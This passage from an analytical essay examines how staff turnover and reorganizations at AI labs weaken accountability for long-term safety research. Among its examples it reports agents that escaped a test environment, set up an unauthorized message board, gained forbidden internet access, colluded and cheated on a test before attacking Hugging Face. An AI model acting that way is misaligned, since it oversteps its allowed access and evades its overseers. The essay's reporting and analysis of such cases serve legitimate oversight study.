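| 4 | 32 | 8 | 20 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 20 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16.0 |

Output recovers in year 3 because the quick fixes are back. In year 4 it jumps to 25.3 as the research from year 1 produces results. The director credits the jump to decisions made in year 3, when she had only 8 people on research. Everything she sees from year 2 to year 5 makes cutting research look like the right decision.

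Her record looks good to others too. Total output over the six years is about 108, compared with 98 if she had kept the even split. The even split would not overtake her until year 9, so a board reviewing her after six years would have little reason to object.

Her first clue that something is wrong comes in year 6, when output falls from 25.3 back to 16 although staffing has not changed since year 3. A one-year delay cannot explain that drop. She might now question whether the delay is one year, or decide that newer models are harder to make safe.

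### When a successor gets the result

Now suppose the team has three directors instead of one. Anna runs it in years 1 and 2, Ben in years 3 to 5, and Carla from year 6. Anna moves people into research, and output averages 12.6 during her two years. Ben moves them back, and output averages 22.2 during his three. Carla keeps Ben's staffing, and output falls by more than a third in her first year.

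Ben has the best results of the three directors, but his two best years come from Anna's research, and his cut to that research causes Carla's bad year. Anna may tell her next employer that long research programmes don't produce results, and Ben may recommend cutting them. Both would be speaking from experience, but neither was there in year 6 to see the evidence against their conclusions.

Knowing the true delay would help with only part of this problem. If Anna knew that research takes three years, she would not judge her programme a failure in year 2. But Ben would still be in the job when the results arrived, and anyone who judged him by output during his tenure would still give him the credit. To correct this, the lab has to record, with each decision, an estimate of when its effects should start to show. Carla needs the same record, because without it she sees only that output fell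 soon after she arrived.

### Learning from intermediate states

Anna could have defended her programme in year 2 if she had been able to show that it was getting closer to a result. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) found that simulated organizations initially undervalue the intermediate steps of long-term strategies and abandon those strategies too early. The time they needed to settle on a strategy grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each extra period of delay. Forcing them to experiment for the first 60% of the simulation helped a lot, and they then found the best strategy in 84–97% of runs. But they needed 24,000 periods to do so when the delay was six periods, compared with 150 when it was one.

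Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, studied a less demanding remedy, in which people learn to value the states that lead to success. In their simulation, an organization faces the equivalent of ten switches, and only one of the 1,024 possible combinations earns a reward. At each move, whoever is responsible for the current combination flips one switch or changes nothing. Once the organization finds the solution, it starts again from a random combination and keeps what it has learned.

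Let Q(s, a) be how valuable people believe action a is in state s. After each move they update that belief:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′)]

R is any immediate reward, s′ is the state the move leads to, and a′ is the action that looks best from there. The learning rate α is 0.2, and γ sets how much credit a move gets for leading to a promising state. If reaching the solution gives a reward of 1, the value of the last move rises from 0 to 0.2 the first time someone reaches it. On a later attempt, a colleague makes a move that leads to the state just before the solution. With γ at 0.9, the value of that move rises by 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036, although it brought no immediate reward. Over many attempts, credit spreads back to progressively earlier moves.

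After 100 attempts, organizations that learned this way needed about 22 moves to find the solution, compared with about 192 for organizations that gave credit only for actual payoffs.

Organizations can also credit too many of the actions that came before a success. Finding the solution the first time took more than 1,000 moves on average, most of them useless. When Denrell and colleagues credited the last 30 moves at once, the organizations improved faster at first but levelled off at a worse result, because they had turned a largely random path into a routine. A research team makes the same mistake if it treats everything it did before a success as a cause of it.

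Staff turnover was usually harmful in this simulation, in which newcomers who had no idea which moves were good replaced some people. When credit spread back one move at a time, any amount of turnover slowed the organization, and replacing the people closest to the solution did the most damage. The exception was an organization following a bad routine after credit had spread 50 moves back. Replacing about 10% of its people once made its search about ten times longer for a while, but afterwards slightly shorter than it would have been without turnover.

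### When milestones mislead

The remedy is of limited use to AI labs because, in the simulation, intermediate states gain value only after someone has reached the solution at least once. During the first search, every state looks equally worthless, so the cleverer way of learning does not help. Labs are still on their first search, since none has yet shown that it can control an AI far more capable than people. They therefore have to choose milestones by argument, and the argument may be wrong.

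Google DeepMind's early scores for sparse autoencoders were poor milestones. Its later test on harmful requests was better because it was closer to what a safety team would want to do. Denrell and colleagues likewise found that simulated organizations quickly learned the value of states near the solution, but needed far more attempts to form beliefs about distant states, and those beliefs were less accurate.

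Yearly scores for the invented lab's deception detector could mislead in the same way, because the planted deceptions used to test it may be a poor guide to real ones. If they are, publishing a rise from 20 caught in 2025 to 45 in 2026 will make people more confident without good reason.

### What does not carry over to research labs

The manager in these simulations gets an accurate payoff every period, which makes learning easier than it is in a lab, where there are only test results and incidents to go on. Labs also get far fewer attempts than the 100 searches in Denrell's simulation or the 240 periods in Rahmandad's.

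Unlike the simulated managers, researchers can learn from more than their own payoffs. They can ask why a method should work, run a small experiment to check, and read about another lab's failure.

In the experiments with people, the experimenters designed the slow strategy to be better, but a slow research programme at a real lab may just be a bad one. When Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards nearer-term work, it may have been swayed by the prospect of quick returns, or it may have judged correctly that the older agenda was worth less. The experiments show that delay can bias such a choice, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether it did so here.

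AI also changes quickly, while the simulated factory doesn't change at all, which Denrell and colleagues list as a caveat. Rahmandad simulated an environment that changes halfway through. Organizations that carried over their old beliefs did worse in the second half than in the first, when they started with no experience, and a new round of experimentation barely helped. This suggests that newcomers may sometimes have an advantage in a field like AI, because they have less to unlearn.

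## How long safety researchers and their leaders stay

Anna, Ben and Carla misread the research programme partly because none of them ran it long enough to see how their decisions turned out. Whether real safety teams have the same problem depends on how long people stay, and no major lab appears to publish average tenure for its safety staff. Outsiders have to rely on company-wide estimates, one former employee's count and news about well-known people.

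### The share still there after two years

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to estimate the share of employees still at each company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

These figures cover all staff, so a salesperson counts as much as a safety researcher. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn page. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because both were founded after the start of 2023, and it warns that profiles may contain errors or incomplete dates.

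Anthropic's small lead over Google DeepMind may be due to chance. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. If SignalFire's figure for Anthropic describes a group of about that size, chance could easily move it 8 or 9 points in either direction. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain by chance.

### From two years to four

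Many safety bets take longer than two years. To extend SignalFire's figures, suppose that people leave at a constant rate. If R is the two-year retention rate, the share who stay through any single year is √R, so after T years:

share remaining = R^(T/2)

If OpenAI's two-year retention rate stays at 67%, 45% of staff will remain after four years (0.67²). If two leaders start a bet together and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that both are still there four years later is 0.45², about 20%.

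| Company | Still there after two years | Still there after four | Both of two leaders there after four | Years until half have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 64% | 41% | 6.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 61% | 37% | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 45% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Meta | 64% | 41% | 17% | 3.1 |

Four people were involved in the invented lab's deception detector: the researcher, her manager and two executives. At a retention rate of 67%, there is a 4% chance that all four are still at the lab for the verdict and a 91% chance that at least one is. At 80%, the figures are 17% and 98%. On these assumptions, a lab can usually find someone who remembers the decision, but that person may know only part of the reasoning. For example, the executive who announced the detector probably can't explain why the threshold was 90.

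The AlphaFold2 team at Google DeepMind allows a rough check of the formula over a longer period. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and the paper describing it came out in July 2021. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that 13 of the paper's 29 named authors had left by August 2026. That leaves 55%, close to the 53% the formula predicts. The match is partly luck, since people who write such a famous paper get more job offers than most. Nolan adds that DeepMind had reassigned most of the authors over the previous year, so the share still working on the original problem is probably much lower than 55%.

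### Arrivals, departures and growth

Zeki mainly measures how many people join a company for each person who leaves. Its analysis uses public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It excludes managers and executives, so it misses many of the people who approve safety bets, and it does not separate safety researchers from the other researchers and engineers.

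The ratio of arrivals to departures at Google DeepMind fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

These ratios depend on hiring as much as on leaving. If a lab loses 10 researchers every year but hires 120 one year and 20 the next, its ratio falls from 12 to 2, although its staff are no more likely to leave. DeepMind's staff may well be leaving faster than before, and Nolan lists many senior departures in 2026, but the ratio cannot establish that.

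The ratio of arrivals to departures can be combined with growth figures to give a rough leaving rate. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by 97% a year since 2022. At that rate, a staff of 100 would grow to 197 in a year. With 5.7 arrivals per departure, the company would have to hire about 118 people and lose about 21, which is 14% of its average headcount that year. SignalFire's figure implies that about 18% leave each year. For Anthropic, the same method gives about 4% from Zeki's data and 11% from SignalFire's. The two sources cover different years and different kinds of staff, but both suggest that people leave OpenAI faster than Anthropic.

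Fast growth also means that most staff are new, whatever the departure rate. If a lab doubles in size each year, growing from 100 people to 400 in two years, at most a quarter of its staff can have been there for two years, even if nobody leaves. More generally, if headcount grows by a fraction g each year, at most 1/(1 + g)^T of the staff can have been there for at least T years. Multiplying this by R^(T/2), where R is the two-year retention rate, allows for departures.

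The table combines Zeki's growth rates for research and engineering staff with SignalFire's retention rates for all staff, so it is only a rough guide.

| Lab | Yearly growth | Most who could have two years' tenure | Two years' tenure, allowing for departures | Four years' tenure, allowing for departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 16% | 13% | 2% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 26% | 17% | 3% |
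| Google DeepMind | 27% | 62% | 48% | 23% |

Anthropic keeps its people longest but has the smallest share of experienced staff. By the same calculation, fewer than 5% of OpenAI's researchers and engineers would have been there for three and a half years, which fits Robinson's remark that being there that long made him one of the longest-serving employees. Anthropic was already growing at this pace in 2023. Pasricha reports that it went from 85 people to 300 that year, so at most 28% of its staff at the end of the year had been there for a year.

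Growth damages accountability less than departures do, because the people who made the decision are still there to answer for it. But in a lab that has quadrupled in two years, most staff never heard the original promise and may not know whom to ask about it.

### Counts of safety staff

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work), and that about 16 remained. Those who had left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, and John Schulman, who, like Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI.

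If the departures were spread over 2024, as Kokotajlo described, OpenAI lost 14 of the 30 in less than eight months. At the company-wide rate that SignalFire found, it would have lost about four. If each person had left independently at that rate, the chance of losing 14 or more would have been about 1 in 200,000. Either safety staff were much more likely to leave than their colleagues, or one departure led to another. Kokotajlo favoured the first explanation because he thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products.

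His count has weaknesses. He was a critic of OpenAI who had left four months earlier, he decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and he gave the figure because so many people had gone. A count in a quiet year would have shown fewer departures. He also said that some of those who remained had moved to other teams after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment. But his estimate includes how many people worked on AGI safety at the start, which news reports of individual departures almost never give.

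Many similar reports have followed. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers resigned from both OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. That July, OpenAI lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. Joshua Achiam, a former head of OpenAI's "mission alignment" team, had resigned four days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Robinson left in October.

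The best-known people to leave Google DeepMind in 2026 worked mainly on capabilities or science, such as John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. But in August Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, so anyone who had agreed a long research plan with Hassabis had a different boss.

### Who has led safety at OpenAI

The public record is most complete for two posts at OpenAI. The head of safety systems is responsible for work such as model alignment, and the head of Preparedness is responsible for assessing whether models could cause a catastrophe. The dates below come from Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, and two 2026 articles in The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

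| Post | Who led it | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Until 2024 | Left OpenAI in November 2024 |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Left OpenAI |
| Safety systems | Saachi Jain | From July 2026, at first as interim head | |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Moved to work on AI reasoning |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | Moved to healthcare AI |
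| Preparedness | No single head; several teams shared the work | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Moved to work on AI that improves itself |
| Preparedness | Separate leads for each type of risk, under Jain | From the end of July 2026 | |

(OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the Preparedness team in July, but does not dispute that separate leads now run the work.)

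Heidecke had worked at OpenAI for about three years before he became head of safety systems, a post he held for only about two. The Preparedness team's three heads served for less than two years combined. A four-year bet that began when the team did would have passed through all three, spent most of a year under no single head, and still had about a year left in December 2026.

None of the three left OpenAI when they gave up the post, so a company-wide retention rate would have counted each of these changes as retention. That would be partly fair, because OpenAI could still ask Mądry why he had chosen a particular test, and his managers still had some authority over him. But someone who has moved to healthcare work within the company has little time to follow an old project, and no duty to speak up if a successor drops its goal.

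The people who check the work change too. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a committee to advise its board on critical safety decisions. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five senior staff. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of those five were still in the same or similar roles. OpenAI also had an internal Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders served one-year terms. A spokesperson said this balanced continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. That is a reasonable aim, but it means the group would normally have four different leaders over the course of a four-year bet.

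OpenAI's leaders get more press coverage than most, so this table can't show whether other labs are more stable. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei still run the company they helped to found in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, gives 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters to a company whose initial members are the seven co-founders. The co-founders can hold Anthropic to a promise for a long time if they want to, though they are unlikely to remember the details of every research project.

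### Why the real figures may differ

The rate at which people leave varies over time. Labs pay staff partly in shares, which typically become the employee's own over several years, so people have a reason to stay until a particular date and less reason to stay after it. A stock listing can have a similar effect, because it makes shares much easier to sell. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that its newly rich staff would leave. If the listing led 30% of them to go, the proportion of hires still there after four years would drop from 64% to 45%, the same as OpenAI's. It is too early to tell whether anything like this is happening.

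The listing may also have made Anthropic's earlier figures look better. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the prospect of shares in a company about to list was one of the things drawing people to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Anthropic can no longer offer that.

Some labs also pay people not to join competitors. According to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop staff joining a company Sutskever had founded. Google DeepMind reportedly kept some researchers on full pay for 6 to 12 months while their contracts barred them from joining a rival. Researchers may still list DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn during those months, which would make its retention look better than it is.

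Departures also cluster. Sutskever and Leike, who led Superalignment together, left in the same month. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* notes that one major departure can prompt others. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him to Anthropic. At OpenAI's rate of departures, the chance that two leaders have both gone after four years is 30% if they leave independently and 55% if they always leave together. The chance that both are still there also rises, from 20% to 45%. A deputy is therefore a much weaker safeguard for a four-year bet if they are the leader's close ally.

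News reports have a different bias. Journalists cover a head of safety who resigns or a researcher who publishes a warning, but they rarely notice an engineer who leaves after four years of maintaining a test. They have even less reason to report that someone stayed. A list of departures can therefore show that turnover happens, but not how common it is. Also, not every departure is a loss. One of Axios' sources called the changes among OpenAI's executives in 2026 a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

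### What labs could publish

A lab could replace most of this guesswork with a small annual table. For the safety staff who joined in each year, it would show the percentage still on the same work, elsewhere in the company, or gone. Suppose eight people started on the invented lab's detector in January 2024, and two years later two still work on it, three have moved to other teams and three have left. The lab's retention rate for this group is 63%, but only 25% of them are still working on the detector.

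The lab could also publish the dates when people start and leave its senior safety posts, and state whether the person who proposed each announced bet is still responsible for it. Payroll records already contain the dates when people join and leave the lab. Tracking what they work on would take more effort because team names change, and someone would have to decide whether a renamed project was still the same one.

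Turnover figures for a team of eight could reveal who had left and perhaps why. A lab could avoid this by publishing combined figures for all its safety teams and giving the breakdown by bet only to its board. The board would then know which bets had lost the people who could explain them, well before the outcomes were known.

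## What happens to a safety programme when its team is reorganized

About 25 people still worked on Superalignment when OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and moved them to other teams. But it was unclear who was then responsible for the programme's public goal, its deadline or the pledge of computing power.

### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team because it expected existing training methods, which rely on people to judge a model's work, to fail once AI became much smarter than people. OpenAI planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI roughly as capable as a human researcher, and then use vast amounts of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning smarter AI.

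The first such system would itself have to be trustworthy, so the team planned to use AI to help people grade work that was too hard for them to grade alone. The team also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious activity inside models. It would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the methods caught the worst of them.

| Promise of July 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
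|---|---|
| Solve the core technical problems within four years | OpenAI closed the team after ten and a half months and has announced no verdict |
| Convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem is solved | OpenAI has published no such case |
| Devote 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 to the problem | People familiar with the team say it never got close to that amount |
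| Build an automated alignment researcher | Jan Leike, who co-led the team, took this aim to Anthropic |
| Share the results widely | The team published a major paper in December 2023, and more work appeared after it closed |

OpenAI hoped that if it fell short, its findings would at least help the company and other researchers to plan. Even a failed programme could do that, provided somebody wrote up its findings.

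### The pledge of computing power

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. The team received far less, through a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

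The pledge was also vague. OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate this. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The table shows how much compute the team should have received under each reading by the time it closed, as a share of one year's use of OpenAI's July 2023 capacity.

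| Reading | Due after ten and a half months |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 17.5% |
| 5% in each of four years | 4.4% |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 0.9% |

If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not meet its commitment under the first reading. Their accounts do not show whether it did under the second. Under the third, OpenAI may not yet have been behind schedule when it closed the team.

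The pledge would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If that power doubled every year, 20% of the July 2023 capacity would be 2.5% of the total three years later, and 5% would be about 0.6%.

OpenAI could also argue that it had pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, to which it expected many teams to contribute. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This would be a larger commitment in one respect, since it is no longer limited to the capacity of July 2023. But it also counts safety work on current products, which OpenAI had described in 2023 as separate from Superalignment, so the company could meet it without giving any computing power to superintelligence alignment.

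Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the firing and never returned to work. The sources said that without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team had to keep asking for computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised.

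### What continued without the team

The paper of December 2023 tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for people and larger models as stand-ins for superhuman AI. They had a small model label examples, trained a large model on those imperfect labels, and measured how much of the gap between the two the large model recovered:

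gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60 and the student could score 90 with perfect labels, a student that scores 78 has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60%. With an added technique that trained the student to favour its own confident answers, a version of GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for training models to predict which answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies align chatbots.

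Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. John Schulman took over as scientific lead for alignment but left for Anthropic in August 2024. The research did continue, and in June 2024 OpenAI published work on CriticGPT, a model that helps people find errors in code written by ChatGPT. This fits the plan to use AI to help people grade difficult work.

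In March 2025 Bowen Baker, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, and his colleagues showed that GPT-4o could monitor the written reasoning of a stronger model for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced significantly more computing power for this kind of monitoring, after OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research.

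So OpenAI kept doing alignment research after May 2024, but it changed which approach it was betting on. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe, according to Kahn. That may have been a good decision, since research on current models gets results sooner. But they announced it in response to a resignation, and didn't say whether the four-year goal had been a mistake, had become less urgent or still stood.

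Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and said he would continue the superalignment mission there. His new team would work on supervising AI with AI, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, all of which had been part of OpenAI's plan. He could take his ideas and experience with him, but not OpenAI's unpublished results or its models. OpenAI had promised to solve the problem by July 2027, but both people who signed that promise had left, and Anthropic had not made the same commitment.

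### Who could answer in July 2027

The four years end on 5 July 2027. Sutskever could explain why he thought the goal was achievable, but according to Kahn's sources, he had no access to the team's work after November 2023. Leike knows more about what the team learned, but he works for a competitor and may have to keep much of it confidential. Murati and McGrew, who could explain why the requests for computing power failed, left OpenAI in September 2024.

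Altman and Brockman are still at OpenAI and can answer for the pledge and for closing the team. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of alignment, is probably the best person to answer the technical question. She has also overseen the company's safety teams since July 2026, but she did not set the goal, and OpenAI has not said whether she or anyone else is now responsible for it.

OpenAI could publish how much computing power it spent on superintelligence alignment, how it calculated that figure, and which parts of the 2023 plan worked. This account would be more useful than a statement that the problem remains unsolved, which few people would dispute. It will be much easier to write if somebody has kept the quarterly budgets and unpublished experimental results.

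### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two programmes had no such deadline. Fortune (2024) reports that Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, which worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for artificial general intelligence. He resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI distributed the team's work. Brundage did report his conclusion that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the company was on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

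According to Brundage's farewell message, which the Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, the economic research team moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining staff went to other teams, and Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was setting up.

Economic research therefore had a single new owner whose job matched the subject. The other work was harder to reassign. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and other policy questions, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that after Brundage left and his team disbanded, she could not see where she could continue this kind of work.

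Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team had seven employees when OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved them elsewhere. Achiam became "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the others would do similar work in their new roles.

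Mission Alignment is more clearly a successor to Brundage's team than to Superalignment. The Next Web calls it Superalignment's successor, which is misleading because its remit was much broader than the technical problem Superalignment had tried to solve, and it was less than a third of the size. A project that Brundage handed to Achiam in October 2024 needed to be reassigned again 16 months later, and Achiam himself left OpenAI in July 2026. Someone may still be working on it, but outsiders cannot find out who. Neither team had a public target, so it is also impossible to say whether OpenAI closed them because they had failed, because they had finished or for some other reason.

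### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Chen wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had now put its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years.

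This is also a promise, although it has no deadline or measure of success. To check it in 2027, someone would need to know when safety staff joined such decisions before the merger. If OpenAI did not record that, the best source is the people who remember the old arrangement, and one of them, the head of safety systems, left as the new arrangement began.

Axios, citing Wired, reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization when the company found that its models had escaped and hacked other systems. The same people may have had to investigate the incident while working out whom they reported to.

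### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, at the end of July and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. The company reportedly called this streamlining (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published that reply.

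The two sides agree on most of the facts. Separate leaders now run the work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. OpenAI could clear that up by saying whether these groups share a budget and write a joint assessment of each new model.

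For accountability, the agreed facts matter more than the name. The Next Web argued that no single team now holds the whole picture. OpenAI's answer identifies one person who could, Jain, but she is also responsible for the rest of the company's safety work. Some dangers fall under more than one of her leaders' subjects. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used hacking skills, coordinated with one another without permission and tried to cheat on a test, and a cybersecurity specialist might notice only the hacking.

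OpenAI had tried something similar while Preparedness had no single head. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the company had distributed preparedness work across several teams and moved all governance to a committee of staff. One former employee told Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" or whether OpenAI had done it, so internal access does not guarantee that staff know the company's commitments.

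OpenAI still ordered the August slowdown under the new arrangement, because its next model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold that the company considers critical. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the staff involved may have used tests that the earlier team built.

### The arguments for integrated and separate teams

Safety staff who help to train a model can change the training data or stop a run when something goes wrong, while a team that first sees the model a month before launch can ask for a filter or a delay. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that Brockman made this case for the summer's changes, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them.

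Superalignment gives some support to this view. It had its own name, a co-founder in charge and a public promise, and it still could not get enough chips. But it was only partly separate, because research leaders decided whether to grant its requests. A team with a guaranteed budget might have done better.

One argument for separating safety from research is that combining them creates a conflict of interest. If Glaese's researchers want to launch a model and her safety staff want to hold it back, she has to overrule one of the two groups. Critics cited by The Next Web say a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. They do not show that this has happened at OpenAI, but anyone responsible for both progress and safety will be under pressure when a launch is close.

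Staff also need to feel able to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers argued that the dismissals would make other safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If OpenAI is right about the breach, it might have dismissed them under any reporting structure. But a safety researcher who sees colleagues lose their jobs may reasonably care whether her own manager also runs the research she is supposed to check.

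For long-horizon bets, the bigger danger of integration is probably distraction. A researcher working alongside the team preparing next month's launch will always have something more urgent to do than develop a method for models that do not yet exist. Her manager, like the simulated factory manager who gives up on process improvement, will see an immediate benefit from moving her to the launch and no immediate harm. Integration therefore seems better suited to tests and safeguards for the next model, while a long-horizon bet needs a budget that the launch team cannot draw on. Its researchers should still have access to the newest models, since much of their work depends on it.

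### What evidence would decide between them

Counting how often managers accept safety advice would not settle the question. Suppose that before a merger, safety staff recommend holding back 4 of 20 launches and managers agree in 3 cases. After the merger, they recommend holding back 1 of 20 and managers agree. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the number of launches held back falls from three to one. Safety staff may have made the other models safe by getting involved earlier, or they may have stopped objecting. To find out which, outsiders would have to examine a sample of launches from both periods without knowing what safety staff had recommended.

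A lab could check for distraction more easily by comparing the share of staff time and computing power that went to work on future systems in the year before a merger and the year after. If that share fell from 30% to 10% without anyone deciding to reduce it, the merger would have effectively ended the lab's bet on that work.

Another useful measure is how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. In late May 2026 an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and gaining forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They had the affected system rebuilt, which wiped the board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had created a new board, and within days they were attacking Hugging Face.

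For about six weeks, one part of the company had information that another part needed. Preparedness had a single head throughout that period, which shows that having a dedicated team was not enough to get the warning passed on promptly. To find out whether staff in an integrated structure would have passed it on faster, OpenAI would have to compare similar warnings from before and after the July changes, including those that turned out to be harmless.

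### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta tried integration earlier. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019. Most members joined the generative AI product group, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. As with Mission Alignment, the staff stayed at the company, but no team remained that could report on the programme as a whole. Layoffs had weakened the team earlier that year, so the break-up may have finished a decline that had other causes.

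Google DeepMind combines the two approaches. In their 2024 account of the lab's safety work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described one team for AGI safety and alignment and another for safety training of the current Gemini models. Long-term projects and work on the next product were therefore in separate teams, but Anca Dragan led the organization that contained both. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, was the AGI team's executive sponsor.

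The AGI team had also just been through a very large reorganization, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in April 2023. Even so, the safety team grew by 39% that year, and some of the people who had backed sparse autoencoders were still there to report the disappointing results in 2025. A bet can survive a reorganization if the people who understand it stay together and keep working on it.

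It is hard to know how much the structure helped. Google DeepMind may simply have had more patient leaders or fewer resignations. Its safety team also increasingly builds its methods into products, so it may face the same pressure to do short-term work as an integrated team does.

### What research on repeated restructuring has found

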